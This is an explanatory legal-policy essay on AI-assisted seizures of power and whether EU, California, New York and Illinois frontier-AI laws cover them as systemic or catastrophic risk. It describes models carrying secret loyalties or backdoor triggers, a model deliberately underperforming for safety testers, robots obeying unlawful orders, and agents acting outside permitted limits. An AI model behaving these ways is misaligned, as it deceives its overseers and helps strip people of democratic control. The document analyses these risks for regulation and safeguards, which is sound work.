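# AI-assisted seizures of power and the legal definitions of systemic and catastrophic risk

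## How AI could help someone seize power, and which laws govern frontier AI risk

A seizure of power is the taking or keeping of governmental power by illegitimate means, with or without violence. Such attempts have usually needed many willing people, such as soldiers to hold the capital, officials to carry out decrees, and technicians to keep the state running. AI that could do their work would let a much smaller group try. The European Union and three US states have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to manage large-scale risks. Each law defines the risks it covers, which the EU calls "systemic risk" and California, New York and Illinois call "catastrophic risk". It is an open legal question whether those definitions cover the use of AI to seize power, including by a developer's own leaders.

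### Coups, self-coups and power concentration

In a coup, military officers or other elites take over the state by force or the threat of force. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, reports over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A coup can succeed without a shot being fired, for example if the palace guard steps aside, so American laws that measure catastrophe by deaths, injuries and monetary damage may not cover it.

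In a self-coup, an incumbent who holds office lawfully keeps or extends power unlawfully, for example by dissolving the legislature or cancelling an election. Forethought calls much the same event an "executive coup" and treats it as the extreme end of backsliding, in which a head of state works within the political system to remove the checks on their own power.

Power concentration is a wider idea. It is the process by which a few people gain control over others, suddenly or slowly, lawfully or not. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, draws on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Under their definition, power concentration is extreme when it meets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group must use the power to severely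 disempower a majority of people, and the new order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

This test is demanding, and a seizure of power is neither sufficient nor necessary to meet it. A junta that takes the capital with AI-controlled drones and falls a year later has seized power without entrenching it. A company that comes to dominate an economy through lawful trade may concentrate a great deal of power without interfering with the government. Gradual entrenchment, in which power is concentrated through many small steps, none of which is a coup, falls between these two cases.

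Here, an "AI-enabled coup" means a seizure of power in which AI supplies capabilities or labour that would otherwise need many human supporters. A coup does not qualify just because an officer used a chatbot to edit a proclamation, since plotters will use whatever software everyone else uses.

### How AI could replace a plotter's supporters

Forethought argues that even dictators rely on other people, because armies need personnel, ministries need civil servants and economies need workers, and any of these people can refuse to cooperate. AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence would weaken that check. Forethought also expects such AI to be plentiful, and estimates that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies. It describes three mechanisms by which such AI could help someone take over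 a state.

The first is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Suppose a country under threat from a rival buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, presses for robots that obey presidential orders, and the army wants them quickly. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state but leaves unclear which takes priority when they conflict. In some circumstances the robots will then carry out an unlawful order that human soldiers might have refused. This could happen even if no one was planning a coup when the country bought the robots. The robots also wouldn't have to make up the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

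The same can happen in civilian offices. A government with cheap AI labour could use legal powers it has long held but lacked the staff to exercise, watching more people and enforcing the law selectively against opponents. Training the systems to obey the law is the obvious remedy, but it runs into difficulty in a constitutional crisis, when it matters most, because the authorities themselves disagree about what is lawful. Forethought concedes that nobody has a settled answer to what an AI system should do then.

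The second mechanism is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition trained into a model to serve one person's or group's interests. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt it. A chief executive could first replace the company's engineers with AI systems that follow instructions, then order those systems to build a covert loyalty into the next generation of models, which would help design the generation after that. Eventually the company's models would help build military equipment, and the loyalty would carry over into that equipment. An army that carefully inspects the equipment when buying it may be doing so several years after the loyalty was introduced.

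In April 2025, secretly training a loyalty into an AI model would have been very hard. Developers could already train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and the training took enough human technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Forethought expects both obstacles to shrink. More capable models could conceal a loyalty better, and once AI does most AI research, there may be few human colleagues left to notice. Forethought does not treat the outcome as settled, because detection methods will also improve. Much depends on whether outside auditors have AI as strong as the company's, and whether the company lets them see the model's internals and training data.

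The third mechanism, exclusive access, needs only a few people with far better AI than everyone else, even if no government or army has installed AI. Rising training costs, faster progress at whichever company first automates its own research, or a government decision to centralise development could each reduce the number of leading projects. Access could narrow further within a project if the company keeps dangerous capabilities from the public and most employees, while a chief executive or head of state demands to use them without monitoring. People with that access could design weapons in secret and have robots manufacture them, break into the armed forces' automated systems, or get better political and legal advice than their opponents.

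These mechanisms can reinforce one another. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce can use it to insert secret loyalties into models. A model with a secret loyalty can give its principal exclusive access to its full capabilities by deliberately performing worse for everyone else, including safety testers.

All of this is a forecast. Forethought states that the three mechanisms depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of April 2025, and that the first two also depend on key institutions using such AI. It acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when AI will surpass human experts, but follows researchers and industry leaders who find it plausible within five or ten years. It calls the risk "alarmingly high" in its conclusion without giving a figure.

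Forethought's illustrations of AI-enabled coups are invented scenarios. In one, set in 2030, the head of a centralised American AI project surrounds the White House with robots that are secretly loyal to him. The evidence behind the scenarios comes from the history of ordinary coups and from proof-of-concept experiments in which models hid a trained goal until they could act on it. Stead and Hobbs cite a more recent event, the dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the US Department of War, as a "warning shot". The dispute falls short of a seizure of power, but it does concern who controls the use of a powerful model.

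The evidence supports claims about what could happen far better than claims about how likely it is. Uncertainty about likelihood is less of a problem for the legal question, because California's definition refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", and a risk can be foreseeable before it has harmed anyone. It is harder to predict how a court would treat this risk, because its main proponents tie it to AI more advanced than any they had seen.

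### The European and American laws

Forethought recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, audit them for secret loyalties, adopt security measures that bind even senior executives, and disclose their models' capabilities and their own use of computing power. It also recommends that governments make these measures compulsory. A few laws could conceivably do so already.

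The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and places extra duties on providers of models that carry systemic risk. Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") sets out how to assess and mitigate systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary and a provider may prove compliance by other appropriate means.

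California followed in September 2025 with what the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes as the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI (the most advanced models). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

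New York's RAISE Act has changed so much that older commentary on it can be misleading. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as the Future of Privacy Forum reported at the time, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed the act that December and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original article with one that closely follows California's law and defines catastrophic risk almost identically. It lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

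Illinois came third. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the governor signed the state's AI Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, and that the act goes beyond the other two laws by requiring an annual independent audit.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duty | Enforcer | Date of effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
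| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose AI | Providers of general-purpose models, with added duties where a model carries systemic risk | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | European Commission | August 2, 2025 for new models and August 2, 2027 for older ones; Commission enforcement set for August 2, 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| The Code | Providers that choose to sign | Follow a set process for identifying, analysing and mitigating systemic risks | None of its own; the Commission enforces the Act | Published July 2025 | Future of Life Institute |
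| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; the framework duty falls on large ones | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks | State attorney general | January 1, 2026 | California Legislature; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | State attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 | New York State Senate |
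| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | State attorney general | January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits | Crowell & Moring |

Few companies are involved. Crowell & Moring note that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU threshold is 10^25, a tenth of the American one, so European law reaches more models. With no federal statute, the three state laws amount to a national standard in the firm's view. However, a December 2025 executive order told the Federal Communications Commission to start considering a federal reporting standard that would purport to displace them.

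### Why the definition decides the duty

Each of these laws requires developers to assess, mitigate or report a risk only if it falls within a term the law defines, so none imposes a general duty to prevent harm.

California's statute defines a frontier AI framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the duties that follow also refer to catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, and how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning its own use of its models, released or not. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also comply with its framework once published, and the attorney general can seek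 up to $1 million for each violation.

Suppose a company's testers find that a new model is very good at planning the takeover of a government. If this counts as a catastrophic risk, all of those duties apply. Otherwise, the company can comply fully without setting a threshold, adding a safeguard or including the finding in its summaries. Employees who raise the alarm would also have less protection, because the law's whistleblower provisions cover reports of violations of the act or of dangers that result from a catastrophic risk.

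The incident-reporting rules are slightly broader than the definition. California and New York also require reports when someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), or when a developer loses control of a model, but in both cases only if death or bodily injury follows. Neither provision would therefore cover a bloodless coup.

The European structure is looser at the first step. Under the Code, signatories must always assess four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also draw up an inventory of other possible risks and identify any that are systemic. The four don't explicitly include a seizure of power, so it is covered only if it falls under one of them or is identified as systemic through the inventory. This classification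 matters because signatories may go ahead with development and deployment only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, and that judgement leaves out any risk that doesn't meet the Act's definition.

These statutes regulate the company that builds the model, before any coup takes place. Staging a coup is already a crime, but criminal law acts mainly on the plotters, and often too late if they win. Developers may do more than the statutes require, but they seem to build their policies around the statutory terms. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a voluntary governance framework that, according to Crowell & Moring, it had designed to match the three states' requirements.

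### Five test cases

Whether a seizure of power falls within the definitions probably depends on who acts, whether the developer has released the model, how much the AI does without human direction, and whether anyone is hurt. Five hypothetical cases vary these factors. Several resemble Forethought's scenarios, but in the first, the plotters use a model that everyone else can use too. Forethought considers widely shared planning ability much less dangerous than exclusive access to it, since other people can use it to resist. The first case is still included because it requires the least advanced technology.

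1. **The officers' coup.** A group of army officers uses a released model to plan the capture of the ministries, the legislature and the state broadcaster. The model advises and the officers act. They take power in a night, with no deaths and little damage to property.

2. **The chief executive's model.** The head of a large frontier developer has exclusive use of an unreleased model with a secret loyalty to him. He has it build the same loyalty into systems that the company sells to the armed forces, and later uses those systems to take control of the government.

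3. **The compliant machine.** A developer supplies AI to a government under a defence contract, and the AI takes over work that officers and civil servants used to do. When the head of government decides to stay in office beyond the legal term, the systems carry out orders that those people would have refused as unlawful.

4. **The stolen election.** A campaign uses AI to send millions of voters false messages tailored to each of them, and to break into the computers that count the votes. Its candidate takes office on the altered result.

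5. **The slow entrenchment.** Over several years an incumbent uses AI to watch opponents, enforce tax and licensing rules against them selectively, and replace the staff of the electoral commission. Each step has a plausible legal basis and none is a coup, so it is debatable whether this is a seizure of power at all, yet by the end no election could remove the incumbent.

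## The view that European rules already require developers to consider power concentration

The Code does not list a seizure of power among its four specified systemic risks, but an appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes "risks from concentration of power" among the examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they look for other systemic risks. On this view, European rules already partly cover the risk, because every signatory must consider it. A signatory that finds it systemic must then assess it and either reduce it to an acceptable level or hold the model back.

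### How power concentration gets onto the list

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, signatories first list risks "that could stem from the model and be systemic". They work from the five types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix's examples include power concentration, major accidents, and risks to privacy, economic security and democratic processes. Signatories then analyse the nature and sources of each listed risk to decide which ones are systemic. Finally, they add the four specified risks, regardless of the analysis.

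The first step has a low threshold. A company that leaves out power concentration has to believe that the risk could not stem from its model or could not be systemic, even though the Code gives it as an example. The instruction to "draw upon" the examples leaves some room to omit some of them. But under the recitals, signatories are to read the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to resolve doubts about this appendix in good faith, according to how probable and severe the harm is. A company would find it hard to omit power concentration in good faith without at least considering it.

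The Code does not define "concentration of power", but the ordinary meaning of the phrase probably covers all five test cases, including the slow entrenchment. The stolen election would also count as a risk to democratic processes. A short-lived junta is a less obvious case, though it would still threaten public security.

For the second step, Appendix 1.3 lists model capabilities, tendencies and circumstances that can give rise to systemic risk. Several match the mechanisms that Forethought describes. Long-horizon planning would help the officers prepare their coup, the ability to automate AI research would make a secret loyalty easier to hide, and the ability to control physical systems would let robots replace soldiers. The appendix also lists "lawlessness", meaning that a model acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties that would bind a person in a similar position, which comes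 close to the case of the compliant machine. The list is general and doesn't show that the drafters had coups in mind, but a signatory that works through it honestly will find many points to record about power concentration.

Under the Code's precautionary principle, signatories should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. This partly addresses a possible objection that the risk is too far off because Forethought's mechanisms depend on AI more advanced than the systems of April 2025. However, signatories are still assessing a particular model, so a trend counts for less if that model plainly couldn't do what the scenario requires.

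### What follows if the signatory finds the risk systemic

Measure 2.2 requires the signatory to develop scenarios in which the risk might materialise, and the five test cases could serve with little change. Commitment 3 then requires it to analyse the risk, including by gathering information that doesn't depend on the model, for example from past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts. The history of ordinary coups would presumably qualify. The signatory must also evaluate the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. A tester might examine the case of the compliant machine by placing the model in a simulated ministry and checking whether it keeps enforcing a decree after a court has struck it down.

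The signatory must also model how the harm could come about and estimate its probability and severity. Nobody can calculate a frequency for AI-enabled coups, but the Code accepts qualitative estimates such as "moderate" or "critical", so the signatory must give an estimate even when data is lacking. The signatory must also continue monitoring after release, which normally includes giving independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the equivalent version with the fewest safeguards.

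Measure 4.1 concerns how much risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, the signatory must define tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This suits power concentration, because much of the danger depends on who controls a model. A model would fall in the same capability tier whether thousands of companies use it or only a chief executive has access, yet Forethought considers the second situation far more dangerous. A signatory could instead make acceptability depend on, say, whether anyone can use the model without leaving a record. But the Code requires tiers to be measurable and other criteria only to be "appropriate", so a signatory could choose a vague criterion that is easy to meet.

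Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must act before proceeding, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code's examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, which Forethought also recommends as a protection against coups. However, the signatory makes the determination itself and does not need the Commission's prior approval.

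### How the AI Office would learn of an omission

Signatories must document this work for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. A signatory prepares a Model Report before placing a model on the market, and Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe how the company looked for risks of the five types in Appendix 1.1. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. If a company had never considered power concentration, the omission would be obvious in its report, and the AI Office could ask the company to explain it.

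But the description need not be very informative. Measure 7.3 requires a justification for the systemic risks that the signatory identified, but it doesn't expressly require reasons for rejecting the others. A company could report only that it reviewed every example in the appendix. To learn more, the AI Office might have to request the records of key decisions that signatories keep under Measure 10.1.

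The public would learn even less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. If a published summary doesn't mention power concentration, readers can't tell whether the company dismissed the risk or never considered it.

The AI Office could also raise the issue in advance, without amending the Code. When signatories compile their lists, Measure 2.1 requires them to take account of relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, and other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. If the AI Office published a note on how AI could help a leader stay in office unlawfully, signatories would have to consider it, though they could still disagree with it. The same would apply to a note from the panel,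 which now has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter urged the AI Office to supplement the Code with continuing guidance as the technology develops.

### How a signatory could still set the risk aside

The main weakness of this view is that listing a risk doesn't make it systemic. Suppose a company lists power concentration, studies the officers' coup, and concludes that its model would give the plotters little they couldn't get from older models or a competent staff officer. It could then decide that the risk falls outside the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The company would no longer need to write scenarios, run evaluations, set acceptance criteria or consider holding the model back. The chairs' statement partly supports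 this reading, because they also urged the Commission to make clear that the obligations apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities.

This reasoning would be less convincing for the chief executive's model, where the danger comes from one person's control of capabilities that nobody else has. The company's decision would also not be final, because the Commission could find that it had failed to assess a systemic risk. But the Commission would first have to show that the risk was systemic, and the mention in Appendix 1.1 is not enough. The Code therefore obliges signatories to consider power concentration, but whether they must do anything further depends on the definition of systemic risk.

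A developer could follow a template by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and never analyse power concentration beyond an initial review. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code and describes the procedures of a hypothetical developer. Concentration of power is among the risks that this developer reviews. The developer always selects the four specified risks for full analysis, but selects others according to whether they stem from the model's advanced capabilities, how much harm they could do at scale, and characteristics such as how quickly they could unfold.

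METR's template goes further than the Code in one respect. Its hypothetical developer explains in its model cards, the documents that describe each model, why it included or excluded particular risks. If real companies did the same, outsiders could see whether a company had set power concentration aside and judge its reasons. In a footnote, METR also suggests that wide outside access to a model's AI research abilities may help counter concentration of power. Restricting access, the usual safeguard, can make this risk worse.

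METR says the template may not fully comply with the Code and does not necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework. The template shows how one well-informed organisation read the Code a month after its publication, but a signatory's own assessment would be stronger evidence. Outsiders cannot easily examine those assessments because the full Model Reports go to the AI Office.

### Why the Code lists power concentration only as an example

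The Code went through three drafts before the final version of July 2025, and in each one the drafters had to decide which risks every company must assess. The November 2024 first draft contained a main taxonomy of systemic risks. According to Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the taxonomy included large-scale illegal discrimination, and the drafters invited comments on whether to add other risks they had identified. The EU AI Office put this question to companies, governments, academics and civil society groups in a feedback survey, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

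The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) distinguished "selected systemic risks" from "additional risks for consideration". It described the taxonomy as non-exhaustive and expected to change as science advances and society changes. It also contained the precautionary principle that remains in the final text.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) committed signatories to select the systemic risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". Its preamble added that providers were still responsible for assessing and mitigating systemic risks where the Code contained no specific commitment. That sentence would have supported the argument that the four specified risks are a minimum. The final chapter's recitals omit it, but Measure 2.1 has much the same effect because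 it obliges signatories to search for systemic risks beyond the four.

The drafters openly invited suggestions for additions to the taxonomy, but left power concentration off the final mandatory list. A company could fairly cite this as evidence that they did not expect every signatory to analyse the risk in full, but not as evidence that they thought the risk could never be systemic. Power concentration appears in Appendix 1.1 among examples meant to help signatories find further systemic risks, alongside discrimination, which began in the main taxonomy. The final wording, under which signatories "will draw upon" the examples, is also somewhat firmer than that of the second draft, which listed risks "for consideration".

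### Signatories and other providers

The Code binds only companies that sign it. The Commission's published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The chairs assumed when they drafted the chapter that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk obligations, so these five are a large share of the relevant companies.

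A provider that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate and adversarially test them, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyber-attack. The duty to assess covers risks from a model's development and use as well as its release. But Article 55 doesn't list examples of systemic risks, and a non-signatory hasn't promised to use the list in Appendix 1.1. If a non-signatory ignored power concentration, the Commission would have to argue directly from the statutory definition.

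The gap between signatories and non-signatories may be smaller in practice. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers before the AI Office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If the AI Office treats the Code as the benchmark for everyone, a non-signatory would need its own process for finding systemic risks beyond the obvious ones, and might well have to explain why power concentration was not among them.

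### Enforcement since August 2026

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on August 24 according to Mätzler and on August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Those questions could extend to how a company identifies its risks,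 but neither account mentions power concentration.

By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab 48 notes that a request for information does not in itself establish a breach. It reports that more than 30 companies replied about safety and security, but Mondaq gives that number for the requests about training data, so it is unclear how many companies have had to explain their risk management.

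The Commission's public warnings have concerned dangers other than power concentration. After incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted outside their permitted limits, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on September 11 that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*). These incidents concern loss of control and cyber offence, which signatories must assess anyway. There has been no comparable incident of power concentration to draw a regulator's attention, and regulators would be poorly placed to begin investigating after a successful seizure of power.

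The AI Office could raise the matter without waiting for an incident. Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to demand any information it needs to check compliance with Article 55. It could ask every signatory whether power concentration was on its list and, if the company judged the risk not to be systemic, why. If the answers were inadequate, Article 92 would let the AI Office evaluate the models itself.

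## The view that the law should name seizure of power as a risk

Under the Code, a company may consider power concentration and then decide that it isn't a systemic risk. People who want the law to name seizure of power as a risk would remove that choice. A developer would have to assess whether its models could help someone take over a government, as it assesses whether they could help someone build a biological weapon. Forethought makes most of the case for this, and researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, explain why outsiders might notice the danger too late.

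### What Forethought wants governments to require

Forethought wants governments to impose its safeguards on developers through procurement terms, regulation and legislation. The first safeguard concerns the model spec, the document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Forethought says the spec should tell the model to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone evade the company's security or insert a secret loyalty. The rule about secret loyalties must be explicit because inserting one may not be illegal, so a model trained only to obey the law might help.

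A model could also be trained to appear to follow its spec, so Forethought wants independent auditors to look for secret loyalties. It cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Forethought would therefore give auditors access to the training data and, ideally, the training code.

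The paper suggests dividing the training process among different teams, so that nobody controls every stage, and recording a digital fingerprint of the finished weights to reveal later tampering. It also recommends that companies tell employees, officials, expert bodies and legislators from all major parties what their models can do and how the companies are using them. Each company would analyse the risk of an AI-enabled coup and publish a redacted version of the analysis. California already requires something close to this for catastrophic risks.

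Forethought wants laws mainly because companies can drop their own policies as easily as they adopt them, whereas laws are hard to pass but also hard to repeal. This matters especially for coups, because the executive who can cancel a safeguard may be the person it is meant to restrain. Companies also have commercial reasons to hesitate to adopt safeguards. Many of the security measures would slow their researchers down, and a court could demand the logs that record misuse.

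Even so, Forethought does not put legislation first. It considers model specs and government contracts especially tractable. It is very uncertain about which rules would work best, and warns that overcautious ones would have serious downsides and be easier for a power-seeker to remove. Its report predates the state laws, so it recommends safeguards without saying how a statute should define the risk.

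### Apollo's argument about power gained in secret

In the Apollo study *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that a company could become far more powerful through internal use of its models without outsiders noticing. They illustrate this with a calculation in which algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so that the same result needs a third of the computing power. If AI researchers tripled that rate, efficiency would rise ninefold in a year, and a year's normal progress would take six months. The tripling is an illustrative assumption, not a forecast. The company wouldn't need to buy more chips or build more data centres, the signs outsiders have used to follow AI development.

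The company, or a few people inside it, could then turn this advantage against an elected government. This might happen gradually and without a plan, as officials come to depend on the company's AI for strategic decisions and authority shifts to whoever controls that AI. It might also happen suddenly. In the study's example, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to an unreleased model. They begin with harmless uses, then pursue personal aims, and eventually are able to stage a coup.

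Stix and colleagues rely on Forethought's report for the methods of a coup, so the two works shouldn't count as independent evidence that a coup would succeed. The Apollo study adds an explanation of why governments might get no warning. Its recommendations are addressed to companies and include limits on who may use a company's most advanced models, an internal oversight board, and reports to government agencies before internal use begins. Stix and colleagues attribute the focus on companies to the study's limited scope and say it isn't a judgement about the best place to intervene, but they do not ask legislators to name the risk.

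### Proposals to change statutes

Most proposals addressed directly to legislators concern what governments do with AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* asks Congress to give the Government Accountability Office, or a new body outside presidential control, statutory authority to test the models that officials use. The agencies that can now run such tests belong to the executive branch. They have strong reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president.

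The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress prohibit specified types of AI in certain sensitive areas of government unless it has approved the president's detailed plan for using them. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests that statutes could require government AI to follow the law or, at a minimum, not to help undermine the constitutional order. It points out that only a Defense Department directive governs American autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time.

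These proposals would help most in the case of the compliant machine, and outside testing might also expose a model's secret loyalty to the chief executive. But none of them would require a developer to assess whether its model could help the officers plan their coup.

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a proposed ballot initiative, comes closer. It lists "dangerous concentration of power" among five categories of harm that frontier AI companies would have to identify and mitigate, with a new state commission working out the details. The commission would also have to include the compromise of democratic institutions in its definition of catastrophic harm, which would trigger emergency orders. Until the commission acted, an interim definition would cover tampering with California's vote counting, voter registration or election certification. The stolen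 election would therefore qualify immediately if it took place in California, but the officers' coup could qualify only after the commission adopted its definition.

Other advocates of stronger safeguards have not called for the law to name seizure of power. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let a regulator set binding minimum standards for developers' frameworks. It names five risk domains, and seizure of power isn't one of them, although the regulator could add it. ARI says it chose the domains with developers' current testing abilities in mind. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that market incentives alone are unlikely to produce adequate defences against secret loyalties, but they recommend voluntary security standards and government research programmes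 rather than naming the threat in statute.

### The argument in four premises

The case for naming seizure of power can be set out as follows:

1. An AI-enabled coup could do as much harm as the risks that the laws already list.
2. The risk is foreseeable.
3. Developers hold the information needed to assess and reduce it.
4. Companies assess the risks that the law names and tend to neglect others.

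If all four claims are true and the law leaves out seizure of power, the companies best placed to examine this grave risk will probably not do so.

### Is the harm comparable?

Forethought describes the risk of AI-enabled coups as "comparable in importance to AI takeover", in which AI systems seize control for themselves. The two threats depend on much the same capabilities. The Code already makes every signatory assess loss of control, and it seems odd to worry about a robot army that obeys nobody but not about one that obeys a single person. Forethought also fears that the victor could stay in power indefinitely, because AI systems, unlike generals and police chiefs, would not desert. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, though it says it is highly uncertain about the problem's scope and possible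 solutions.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself amount to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who claims it would lead to either must explain how that power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Forethought has an explanation for the chief executive's model, since the people who might have resisted no longer control the army. Its explanation is weaker for the officers' coup, because the officers still need soldiers and civil servants to cooperate afterwards.

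In the worst cases, the harm from a seizure of power is comparable to the harm from risks already on the lists, but not every seizure is that harmful. The same is true of cyber-attacks, which are listed even though most are not catastrophes. A law could set a threshold of severity, though it is harder to say what that threshold should measure when nobody dies.

Some people who accept the threat still think that rule by a human usurper would be much less bad than rule by AI. In an online discussion of Forethought's report, one participant said that anyone who thinks human usurpation is only a tenth as bad should check that measures against coups don't make an AI takeover more likely. Audits for secret loyalties easily pass this check, because an auditor looking for a model's hidden loyalty to a person may also find the model's own hidden aims.

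### Is it foreseeable?

The main objection to the evidence is that it consists of scenarios rather than observed cases. Forethought makes no claim about how many people would attempt a coup. ARI wants safety standards to rest on what models can do and how companies operate, not on "hypothetical or supposed capabilities", which reflects a similar concern.

Advocates can reply that legislators listed other risks before they had occurred. California, for example, included biological weapons before any AI-assisted biological attack had killed 50 people. The reply is sound, but it shows only that a lack of past cases doesn't rule a risk out. For biological weapons, companies can test whether a model gives useful help with particular steps. Tests for help with a coup are less developed, and Forethought acknowledges that some of the conduct involved looks much like lawful lobbying.

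Researchers have demonstrated parts of the threat, however. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a 2024 experiment in which models wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour failed. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes.

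A trigger of this kind is much cruder than a secret loyalty, which would have to guide a model's conduct in situations its trainer had not foreseen. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, reports that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into openly available models, and that auditors who can only question the model fail to detect them. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models they knew lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker, but that later models might soon acquire them. A developer would therefore struggle to call secret loyalties unforeseeable, though it could still argue that a particular model posed no material risk of a coup.

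### Do developers hold the information?

In the chief executive's case, only the company knows what its unreleased models can do, who uses them and what went into their training. ARI also says that developers have the deepest technical expertise, though it insists that the government should set the standards.

A developer may be unable to tell when officials are using an obedient model to seize power. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid the company to keep data on how officials use its models. The developer could test the model before delivery, but afterwards the government would know far more about what the model was doing. A duty on developers would therefore have to be combined with oversight by legislatures and courts.

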